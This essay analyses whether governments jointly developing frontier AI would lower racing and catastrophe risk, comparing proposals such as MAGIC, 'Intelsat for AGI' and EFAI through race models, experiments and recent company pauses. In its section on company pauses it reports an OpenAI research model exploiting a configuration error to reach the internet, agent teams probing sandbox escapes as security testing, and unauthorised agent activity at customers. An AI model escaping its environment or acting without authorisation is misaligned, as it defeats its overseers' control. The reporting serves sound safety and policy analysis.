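# Whether shared international control makes frontier AI development safer or riskier

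## What shared control is, and what it is compared with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. Competing private companies currently build nearly all of it. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed that several governments instead build the most advanced systems together, in one organisation that they own and direct. Supporters think this would be safer, mainly because the organisation would have less reason to race and more people would review each risky decision. Critics expect the same problems they see in most committees of governments, including delay, unclear responsibility, leaks, and members who trade their consent for favours.

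The proposals usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. We can ask who should be in charge of building it without settling when it will arrive.

Shared control means that no government can make the main decisions about development and deployment alone. A joint project is a single organisation, owned and directed by several governments, that develops frontier AI. A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the research and training that produced it.

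Governments can own a project jointly without sharing control of it. If ten governments pay for a laboratory but one has enough votes to decide everything, only that one has control. Two governments could also share a good deal of control over deployment without any joint project, if each had a legal right to block a private company's releases. Most of the safety claims depend on control, so it matters who could actually overrule whom in each proposal.

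### Three things that are easily mistaken for it

In outside inspection, a developer's work is checked by bodies that neither own nor direct it. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body of this kind. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relayed the news from Reuters, the body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. An inspector might have the legal power to stop a release, but others would still decide what to build, how fast to build it, and how much to spend on safety.

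Governments could also sign a treaty that limits national projects, for instance by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Each country would keep its own developers and secrets, and promise to stay under the cap. This is close to how arms control usually works. The best-known plans for a joint project also include such a treaty. They set up one shared developer and then restrict everyone else. If a joint project did end the race, the reason might therefore be the restriction, which governments could in principle adopt without owning anything together.

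Some proposals are for international research laboratories that would not build frontier systems. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, whose members pooled money and expertise to build accelerators on a scale that, according to Chatham House, no single country could have reached alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which sorts possible international bodies by function, distinguishes an "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models, from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would spread access to advanced AI itself. Frazier, in a paper for Lawfare's series *The Digital Social Contract*, argues for an international body devoted to research on AI's risks. Such a laboratory could do a lot of good, but most of the arguments for and against shared control would not apply to it, because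 its members would have no frontier system of their own to release or withhold.

### Three proposals

The most sweeping proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). One highly secured facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would have cloud-computing companies enforce the limit, and would later monitor specialised chips as well. Researchers inside the facility would start from models at the level of the largest then in existence (GPT-4, in 2023), look for designs that people can interpret and bound, and move to more capable models only after showing that the current ones were safe. If they could not, they would stop building and wait. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses.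 Computing power becomes a worse proxy for capability as algorithms improve, so the limit would have to fall over time. One central laboratory may make slower progress on safety than many separate groups. Wide membership also makes secrecy harder, so they propose including many states in the moratorium but few in the most sensitive research. They set political feasibility aside and leave open how member states would make decisions, which is a large gap in a plan for shared control.

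In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill outlined "Intelsat for AGI". He modelled it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s under American leadership. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, but not as a founder. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need its approval to train any other model above a threshold, which the draft treaty sets at 10^27 arithmetic operations.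 Non-members that respected the threshold would receive a share of the profits and restricted access to the models, while those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade. The United States would hold a majority of the votes, but the most serious decisions would need wider consent, and each founder would keep part of the encrypted model weights if technically feasible. The United States could therefore make most everyday development decisions alone, but deployment would be under shared control. MacAskill grants that the larger training runs would bring AGI sooner. He would accept this in exchange for a larger capability lead over the nearest rival, because a developer with a large lead can pause for a while without being overtaken.

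"CERN for AI" refers to a range of plans that differ on fundamentals. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (August 2025) found no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body, and sorted the existing visions into five concepts. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the frontier efforts into a single secure, safe and transparent project. This is close to MAGIC, which a September 2023 essay in TIME presented as a sort of CERN. By contrast, *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, calls for €30–35 billion over three years for a European institution with trustworthy AI as its core mission. It also argues that Europe should be able to build its own frontier models, citing economic performance and strategic autonomy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance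 Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) takes a similar approach. It recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the capable states other than the United States and China, and cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

These differences matter a great deal for safety because they affect race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work to finish before a rival. Brundage's merger would tend to reduce that pressure by removing competitors, whereas a successful European or bridge-power project would tend to increase it by adding one. This would be true even if both had several governments on the board and a sincere commitment to trustworthy AI. It is therefore hard to assess an argument for "a CERN for AI" without knowing which kind of project it refers to.

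### Safer than what?

Whether shared control makes AI safer has no answer until somebody says what would happen otherwise. Four alternatives come up again and again:

- private firms that compete with one another under government regulation;
- one national project, which in practice usually means an American one;
- a project led by the United Nations, with nearly every country inside;
- a halt to frontier development, for a time or for good.

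"Safer" also has to mean safer from a particular danger. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people in charge and they cannot stop it. Theft means that outsiders copy the model weights, and they may then build something more advanced with less care. Abuse means that whoever legitimately controls the system, such as a president or the head of a company, uses it to seize or entrench power. The last danger is war between states, either because one fears what another will be able to do with AI or because AI has made new weapons available.

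Forethought compares an international project with the first three alternatives, and all four dangers figure in the note. Sorted by danger, the considerations fall out like this:

| Danger | Compared with regulated private firms | Compared with a US-only project | Compared with a UN-led project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Lower: a monopoly reduces racing and leaves more time | Could go either way: a larger lead gives room to pause, but bureaucracy can bring incompetence or a lost lead | Could go either way: less risk of stalemate in the Security Council, but more racing if China stays out |
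| Theft | Lower: governments may bring better security | Higher: more actors make secrets harder to keep | No clear difference given |
| Abuse | Higher: power is more centralised | Lower: members constrain one another | Probably lower: fewer concessions to authoritarian states |
| War | No clear difference given | Probably lower: less pressure to build dangerous military applications | Higher: China is less likely to be inside |

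In the rows on theft and abuse, the effect of shared control depends on which alternative it is compared with. A joint project may guard its model weights better than a private company does, since governments know how to run secure facilities, but worse than a single government would, since nine governments have more employees, buildings and politicians than one. People who disagree about whether shared control improves security can therefore both be right if they have different alternatives in mind. Shared control does more to prevent abuse when the alternative is a project under one president, because several governments watching each other can check any one of them. It helps much less when the alternative is half a dozen firms that no one could have commanded all at once.

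These entries are reasoned guesses, and MacAskill presents them as such. There is no record of past AGI projects to estimate them from. The rows also can't simply be added up, because the dangers increase each other. For example, a theft that lets a careless rival catch up also makes loss of control more likely.

The note has no column for a halt. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a current advocate of one, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, who in November 2026 called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A joint project looks worse on almost every count than a halt that everybody respects, because it would create a dangerous system that would otherwise not exist. However, some parties might not respect a halt.

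An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next couple of decades is 10% with competing firms and 6% with a joint project. Suppose also that the risk is 1% under a halt that holds, but 15% if the halt collapses into a hurried race after several states have secretly hoarded chips. If the halt is as likely to collapse as to hold, its overall risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%. The joint project is then far riskier than the halt that advocates of a halt describe, but somewhat safer than the one they could expect to get. If the halt instead has a 90% chance of holding, its overall risk falls to 2.4%, and it becomes safer than the joint project.

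Joint projects should also be discounted for the gap between plan and practice, which proposals tend to leave out. The MAGIC proposal describes a facility with a monopoly and a moratorium that works. A fair comparison would set existing regulated firms against MAGIC as it would work in practice, including the possibility that one large country declines to sign.

### Vetoes and default outcomes

Any project with several owners needs rules for handling disagreement. Two features of those rules are especially important, and they are easiest to see in a smaller case.

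Suppose four households own a building and share its gas boiler, and their contract requires all four to consent to any decision about it. Each household then has a veto, the power of one member to prevent a decision. One winter an engineer reports that the boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide. Three households want to switch it off, but the fourth refuses. The result depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the members cannot agree. If the boiler runs until all four vote to stop it, the fourth household can keep it running, and people may die. If a warning shuts the boiler down until all four vote to restart it, the fourth household can no longer keep it on, but any one household can keep the heating off for the whole building, even if there is no leak.

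If every government in a joint project has a veto, the effect depends on whether work continues or stops when they deadlock. A veto protects the members who want to carry on if work continues by default, and those who want to stop if it doesn't. When a test turns up a worrying result, the members could make two kinds of error: a missed danger, where they proceed with an unsafe system, and a false alarm, where they stop a safe one. MAGIC leans heavily towards stopping, since its researchers may not move on until they have shown the existing models to be safe. It therefore accepts false alarms, possibly long ones, in order to miss fewer dangers.

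A hold-out is a member who withholds consent in order to be paid for giving it. For example, one of several households sharing a boiler may know that the boiler is dangerous but refuse to vote to switch it off until the others pay for its new kitchen.

### Who wants what, as of December 2026

Supporters of a joint project differ widely in how confident they are. The TIME essay claims that "without competitive pressures" MAGIC can ensure adequate safety and security. This is hasty, because it assumes that the moratorium works, and because an organisation with no rivals can still be careless, badly run, or in a hurry for reasons of its own. In Forethought's note, MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he is not confident in this. His main hesitations are that the regime would be so unusual, that bureaucracy could make decisions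 worse, and that the regime would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He is more confident that someone should work out a good version in detail now, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders adopt whatever plan is available.

Few people in power are seeking shared international control yet. In remarks VOA reported in November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, the term his administration now prefers for AI. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the bloc's existing AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report. The main US instrument is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, which has voluntary commitments and no formal enforcement. So the world currently has the first of the four alternatives,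 competing firms under regulation, in a fairly light form.

The United States and China are discussing AI, but none of the reported items involves building anything together. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two countries would open a standing dialogue on superintelligence, to meet by November. Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda that covered shared practices for testing advanced models, human judgment, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

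The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the states are preparing a consortium to hold their computing capacity, and this consortium would be the shareholder of a non-profit company that hires the researchers and picks the projects. The first phase is supposed to mobilise more than €1 billion, though not all of it in cash. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years in a mix of funding, computing time and engineering help.

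EFAI would come close to a joint project in its ownership, but it is much less clear whether it will develop frontier AI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint lab to work on frontier models. However, the research directions that Libnanews lists are models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, with the details left to managers who have not yet been appointed. The scale is also modest. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night, and the announced total is around a thirtieth of what CFG thought a European CERN for AI would need.

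EFAI's purpose also differs from the one advocates of shared control have in mind, because European leaders presented it as a way to enter the competition. HotNews' *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reported that, at the summit where the leaders announced EFAI, President Macron said Europeans could win this race and wanted to, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of the risks of depending on American and Chinese technology. As of December 2026, no group of governments jointly owns and directs an organisation that is building frontier AI. EFAI's two legal entities do not exist yet, and it plans to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.

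## Whether a joint project removes the pressure to race

The main safety argument for a joint project is that its developers would have less reason to hurry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contains a compact version. Developers who wish to slow down, or claim to, can't do so now because rivals would overtake them, whereas a single project could choose its own balance between building AI and making it safe. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

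1. Developers who fear losing to a rival cut safety work in order to finish first.
2. They cut less when they have fewer rivals, or a longer lead over the nearest one.
3. A joint project would bring fewer rivals or a longer lead.
4. The people running it would spend the time gained on safety.

The conclusion holds only if all four premises are true. The third depends on who stays outside the project, and the fourth is easy to forget because "less rushed" sounds like it means "safer".

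The first premise is plausible for governments as well as companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. How much risk they would tolerate presumably depends on how close the rival is and how bad its victory would be. Both factors appear in the best-known model of what makes an AI race more or less dangerous, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

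### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions. Each also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. So a team that chooses s = 0.7 gives up 0.7 of its speed, and if it wins anyway, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

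Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the lead, the difference in capability between the strongest team and the runner-up, and let s be the leader's safety level. The runner-up has two options:

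- **Stay behind.** The leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
- **Overtake.** The runner-up has to make up the difference in capability by taking fewer precautions, so its safety level must be slightly below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.

The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so es = Δ, and s = Δ/e.

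The leader's safety settles at the lead divided by enmity (e), or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as e. If the leader takes more care than this, the runner-up gains by overtaking, and if it takes less, it runs an unnecessary risk, since it could have been safer and still won. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, although they describe the runner-up's choice only briefly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs and arrive at the same formula.

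Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and e is 0.8. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it wins with a safety level of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the chance of a disaster is 62.5%. The third developer makes no difference because it is further behind and would try to overtake only if the leader's safety rose above 0.5.

If the first two developers merge, and the merged team is no more capable than the stronger of them was, its lead over the remaining rival is 0.4. Safety rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster falls to 50%. The technology and the developers' concern for safety are unchanged, but the larger lead lets the merged team take more precautions before its rival is tempted to overtake. If the second and third developers had merged instead, again without gaining capability, there would also have been one fewer rival, but safety would have stayed at 0.375.

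Everyone in the original race would prefer a binding agreement on complete safety. Without one, the leader's expected payoff is 0.375 and each of the others gets 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. With complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.2. But an unenforceable agreement would fail, because once the leader had adopted full precautions, the runner-up could set its own safety just below 0.7, win, and expect almost 0.7 instead of 0.2. A merger is one way to prevent this, since the runner-up no longer has a separate team that could overtake the leader.

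Safety could also improve without a merger. If the three developers stayed separate but enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.6, safety would be 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, the same as if the first two merged. Bova and colleagues show how a contract called a windfall clause could lower enmity. Every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, which makes winning worth less and losing less bad. If the developers value the donated money as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 25% lowers effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.6. If they think a donation is 40% as bad as a disaster, they need to pledge about 36%. The clause could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no developer would be bound before its rivals.

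Bova and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the contract, which is that the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it. A joint project has some advantage in enforcement because its members own the system together from the start, but the reduction in race pressure comes from sharing the prize.

### How many teams, and what they know

So far the teams' capabilities were fixed. To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is 1, a team with zero capability could match the most capable team possible by taking no precautions while the other team took all of them.

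They then consider three assumptions about what the teams know. With e = 0.8 and μ = 1, their formulas give these average chances of a disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 3 | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 80% | 79% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in every column. In the last column, this is because the average gap between the first and second teams is smaller when there are more teams. Going from three teams to two lowers the risk by about ten percentage points, which is worthwhile, but a disaster is still more likely than not.

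However, a merger would make a disaster more likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of a disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely to all be weak than two are. Frontier AI probably doesn't fit this case, because developers can try each other's released models and have a fair idea of who is ahead.

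More surprisingly, the danger in the model is lowest when teams know nothing about how capable any team is, because a team that learns that a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions further. This is a problem for arrangements where countries keep their own projects and report their progress to each other. It is less of a problem inside a full merger, which has no separate rival to react to. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements require. The finding is also hardly a case against inspection, because inspection might reveal dangers as well as capabilities, and every team in the model already knows exactly how risky its own choices are.

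A race also doesn't always need fixing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which developers tend to copy the most successful strategy. A developer that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained. In one case, ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the main prize is near. Developers then mostly choose safety without intervention if the chance of a setback is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they do better on average when they all ignore safety. Between those figures, they would all be better off if everyone chose safety, but competition pushes them to ignore it.

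Ending the race does the most good in this middle range. Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses in the main analysis, so the lower threshold does not show what level of risk the public should tolerate. When the prize is far away, safe developers tend to do better, because the steady returns along the way matter more than reaching it first. The premise that rivals cut safety is therefore most credible when they think a decisive prize is close.

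### When everyone joins

If every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model joins one project, no rival is left to overtake it, so the project can take every precaution. Its safety level is then 1, and the chance of a disaster is zero.

This looks like a strong argument for a worldwide project, but it follows directly from how the model works. The only cost of safety in the model is speed, and speed is only useful for beating someone. Take away the someone and safety is free. A real project would have several other reasons to economise on it:

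- **Impatience.** Members may want medical advances or economic growth soon, preferably while the leaders who paid for the project are still in office.
- **Budgets.** Safety tests need staff and computing power, and finance ministries will ask whether all of them are necessary.
- **Prestige.** A government that has spent billions may want something to show at a summit, even if nobody else is about to show anything.

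*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes impatience and tries to measure it against the other motives. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research on stronger systems, safety research and serving customers. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

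These outcomes differ for two reasons. A company that goes faster improves its own chance of winning, and it bears only a third of the extra danger because a catastrophe would also destroy its rivals' prospects. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. The contest accounts for less when it is removed second, and its average share across both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A joint project that included every developer would address both problems at once, an advantage that the simpler race model doesn't capture.

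Impatience plays a small part in the pressure to race. Gan gives each company a discount rate of 0.25% a month, which triples to 0.75% because each counts only a third of the danger. But the model assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and for that their total incentive to save a month has to be 8.3%. The rest comes from the contest. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that level of research, so its large share is partly a result of how the model was set up. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce that much research.

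Even the coordinated companies accept a 4.1% chance of catastrophe, which would be an extraordinary risk in any other industry. They also ignore losses to the rest of the world. Governments might be more careful, because they answer to some of the people who would suffer those losses, or less careful, if they are more impatient than the companies in Gan's model. The model gives no reason to think that a project without rivals would be completely safe.

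The 69-month case also gives no special reason to prefer joint ownership, because its companies are still separate and only obey the same speed limit. Gan finds that complete and immediate publication of research would have the same effect, because nobody could get ahead. Real publication would fall well short of this, though, and would also help foreign rivals. One company slowing down alone works much less well, since its rivals slow only part of the way. Supporters of a joint project therefore need to explain why it would be easier to agree on, or harder to cheat on, than a common limit.

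### What the extra time is for

Gan's model depends heavily on the fourth premise, because slowing down helps in the model when people keep learning about safety in the meantime. A year of safety research at the baseline rate multiplies the danger of every later stage by about 0.36. Gan assumes that learning would continue at half speed if the project dropped all the computing power it had set aside for safety, in which case the factor would be about 0.60. If nobody learned anything, the delay would bring no benefit from knowledge and would add months during which a dangerous system was in use.

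A two-year lead could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* similarly says that a global project addresses AI's risks only indirectly, by allowing enough resources to go into research that prepares for them. But the project doesn't ensure that this happens. Members could instead use their lead to save money, or lose it through slow decisions or the theft of the model weights.

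A further objection is that researchers may not learn much by waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this objection fairly in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. To make advanced systems safe, researchers may need to study them, and such systems could also do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and there is less to gain from a lead.

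The objection is a good reason to care about when the delay happens. Researchers might learn less from a year's pause with today's systems than from a year's pause with stronger ones, provided the stronger systems are still under control. Both MacAskill's plan and MAGIC allow such later pauses, but they would support the fourth premise better if they specified what share of staff and computing power must go to safety during a pause.

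### The race as an experiment

These models make assumptions about how people respond to rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested those assumptions by having people play a race game online.

Participants played in pairs, each in charge of an imaginary company. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned them 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. After five rounds the race could end at any time, and it was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and if the players were level, they split the points.

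The winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the race's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would have a 20% chance of losing everything.

The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. People didn't behave measurably more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

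The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The result was statistically strong (p = 0.002) and held up when the researchers changed the other factors in the analysis.

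The effect of falling behind was less robust, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this result was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead seems to have increased the odds of another Unsafe choice.

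These patterns fit the first premise reasonably well. They also bear on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that a country shouldn't treat a rival's decision to race as fixed, because its own conduct influences that decision. If people tend to match their rival's last move, the rival can influence them towards safer choices as well as riskier ones. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that choices in a repeated game depend on everything that came before, so the regressions don't show that one Unsafe choice caused the next.

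The experiment provides much less evidence about the second premise. Every participant in every condition had exactly one rival, so the results can't show whether removing rivals makes people safer. That would require some people to play alone or against several others. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round regardless of the race, so a lone player might well have made some too. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risks, whereas the disasters that worry supporters of a joint project would hurt everyone.

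A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), gave the game to language models and added races with three to five players. Over the first five rounds of the two-player game, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. Two of Anthropic's Claude models chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. Human participants chose it 56% of the time, and individual people varied far more than repeated runs of any one model.

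Adding competitors had no general effect, and even the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. By default, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers described its company's executive as very willing to gamble, those figures were 63% and 50%.

This finding deserves little weight. In a separate check, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can evidently produce a sensible-looking move without following the game. Pham and colleagues apply their results only to the models and prompts they tested, and the results are no guide to how nine governments would behave.

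### Companies under competition

The conduct of AI companies is better evidence, though harder to interpret. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a safety policy in 2023. Under it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

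The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change with reasoning that resembles a race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

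The replacement for the promise is even closer to the model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable AI model of its own, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. The company is therefore promising to be more careful when it is well ahead or when its rivals are careful too, which strongly supports the first two premises, at least as a description of how one company thinks about its own position.

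Anthropic's account doesn't prove that competition caused the change, because a company that wants to keep building has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. Anthropic (2026) also said, in announcing the change, that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. Removing rivals wouldn't make the tests more conclusive. It wouldn't provide those protections either, although a project backed by several governments' security agencies might.

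Later in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most important work anyway. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and tightened its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

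Anthropic's pause is harder to explain with a simple race model, because no accident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of his essay in which he called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. The delay was more than Anthropic's February commitments required, unless the company believed it was unusually far ahead.

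UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if security hadn't improved enough by January.

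So the strongest form of the first premise, that no developer can slow down while others continue, is false. A weaker form, that competition shortens pauses, has not been ruled out. These pauses lasted 11 days and at least six weeks, and nobody knows how long the same companies would have stopped without rivals. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be much closer to Gan's common rule than to a joint project, since the companies would remain separate.

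OpenAI's pause suggests an incentive for caution that the race models leave out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every failure is a disaster for everyone, so a developer has no special reason to avoid being the one that causes it. Most real failures are smaller and have an identifiable culprit. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, which it sells to businesses. Competition can encourage developers to guard against this kind of accident, because customers can switch to a rival. A joint project with no competitors wouldn't face that pressure, so its members would have to impose the discipline themselves.

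## Rivals left outside and rivalry within the project

A joint project may leave fewer serious rivals, or a longer lead over the nearest one, depending on who joins. All the leading states might join, some might form a coalition that excludes another, or states that are behind might combine to catch up. People call all three international cooperation, but they have very different effects on a race.

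### What membership does to the lead

In the example race, the three developers had capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Safety was the leader's lead (0.3) divided by enmity (0.8), or 0.375. Now suppose each developer belongs to a different state.

If all three states join, no rival is left and the model gives complete safety.

If the leader and the second state merge, their lead over the third is 0.4 and safety rises to 0.5. But the excluded state may fear the coalition more than it feared either member alone. If its enmity rises from 0.8 to 1, so that it considers the coalition's success as bad as a disaster, it will take bigger risks to overtake, and safety falls to 0.4/1 = 0.4. This is still slightly safer than the original race, but four-fifths of the improvement is lost. If the excluded state also works harder and raises its capability from 0.5 to 0.6, safety falls to 0.3, which is lower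 than in the original race.

If the two lagging states pool their work and reach 0.8, the leader is only 0.1 ahead. Its safety falls from 0.375 to 0.125.

| What happens | Lead | Runner-up's enmity | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original race | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| All three join | No rival | – | 1 | 0% |
| First and second merge | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Same merger, outsider more hostile | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
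| Same merger, outsider more hostile and faster | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Same merger, outsider less hostile | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Second and third pool their work | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

The row with a less hostile outsider shows that a coalition has some influence over how dangerous exclusion is. MacAskill's plan offers rewards to cooperative non-members, which might make them less hostile, but it also threatens to cut off trade with the others, which might make them more hostile.

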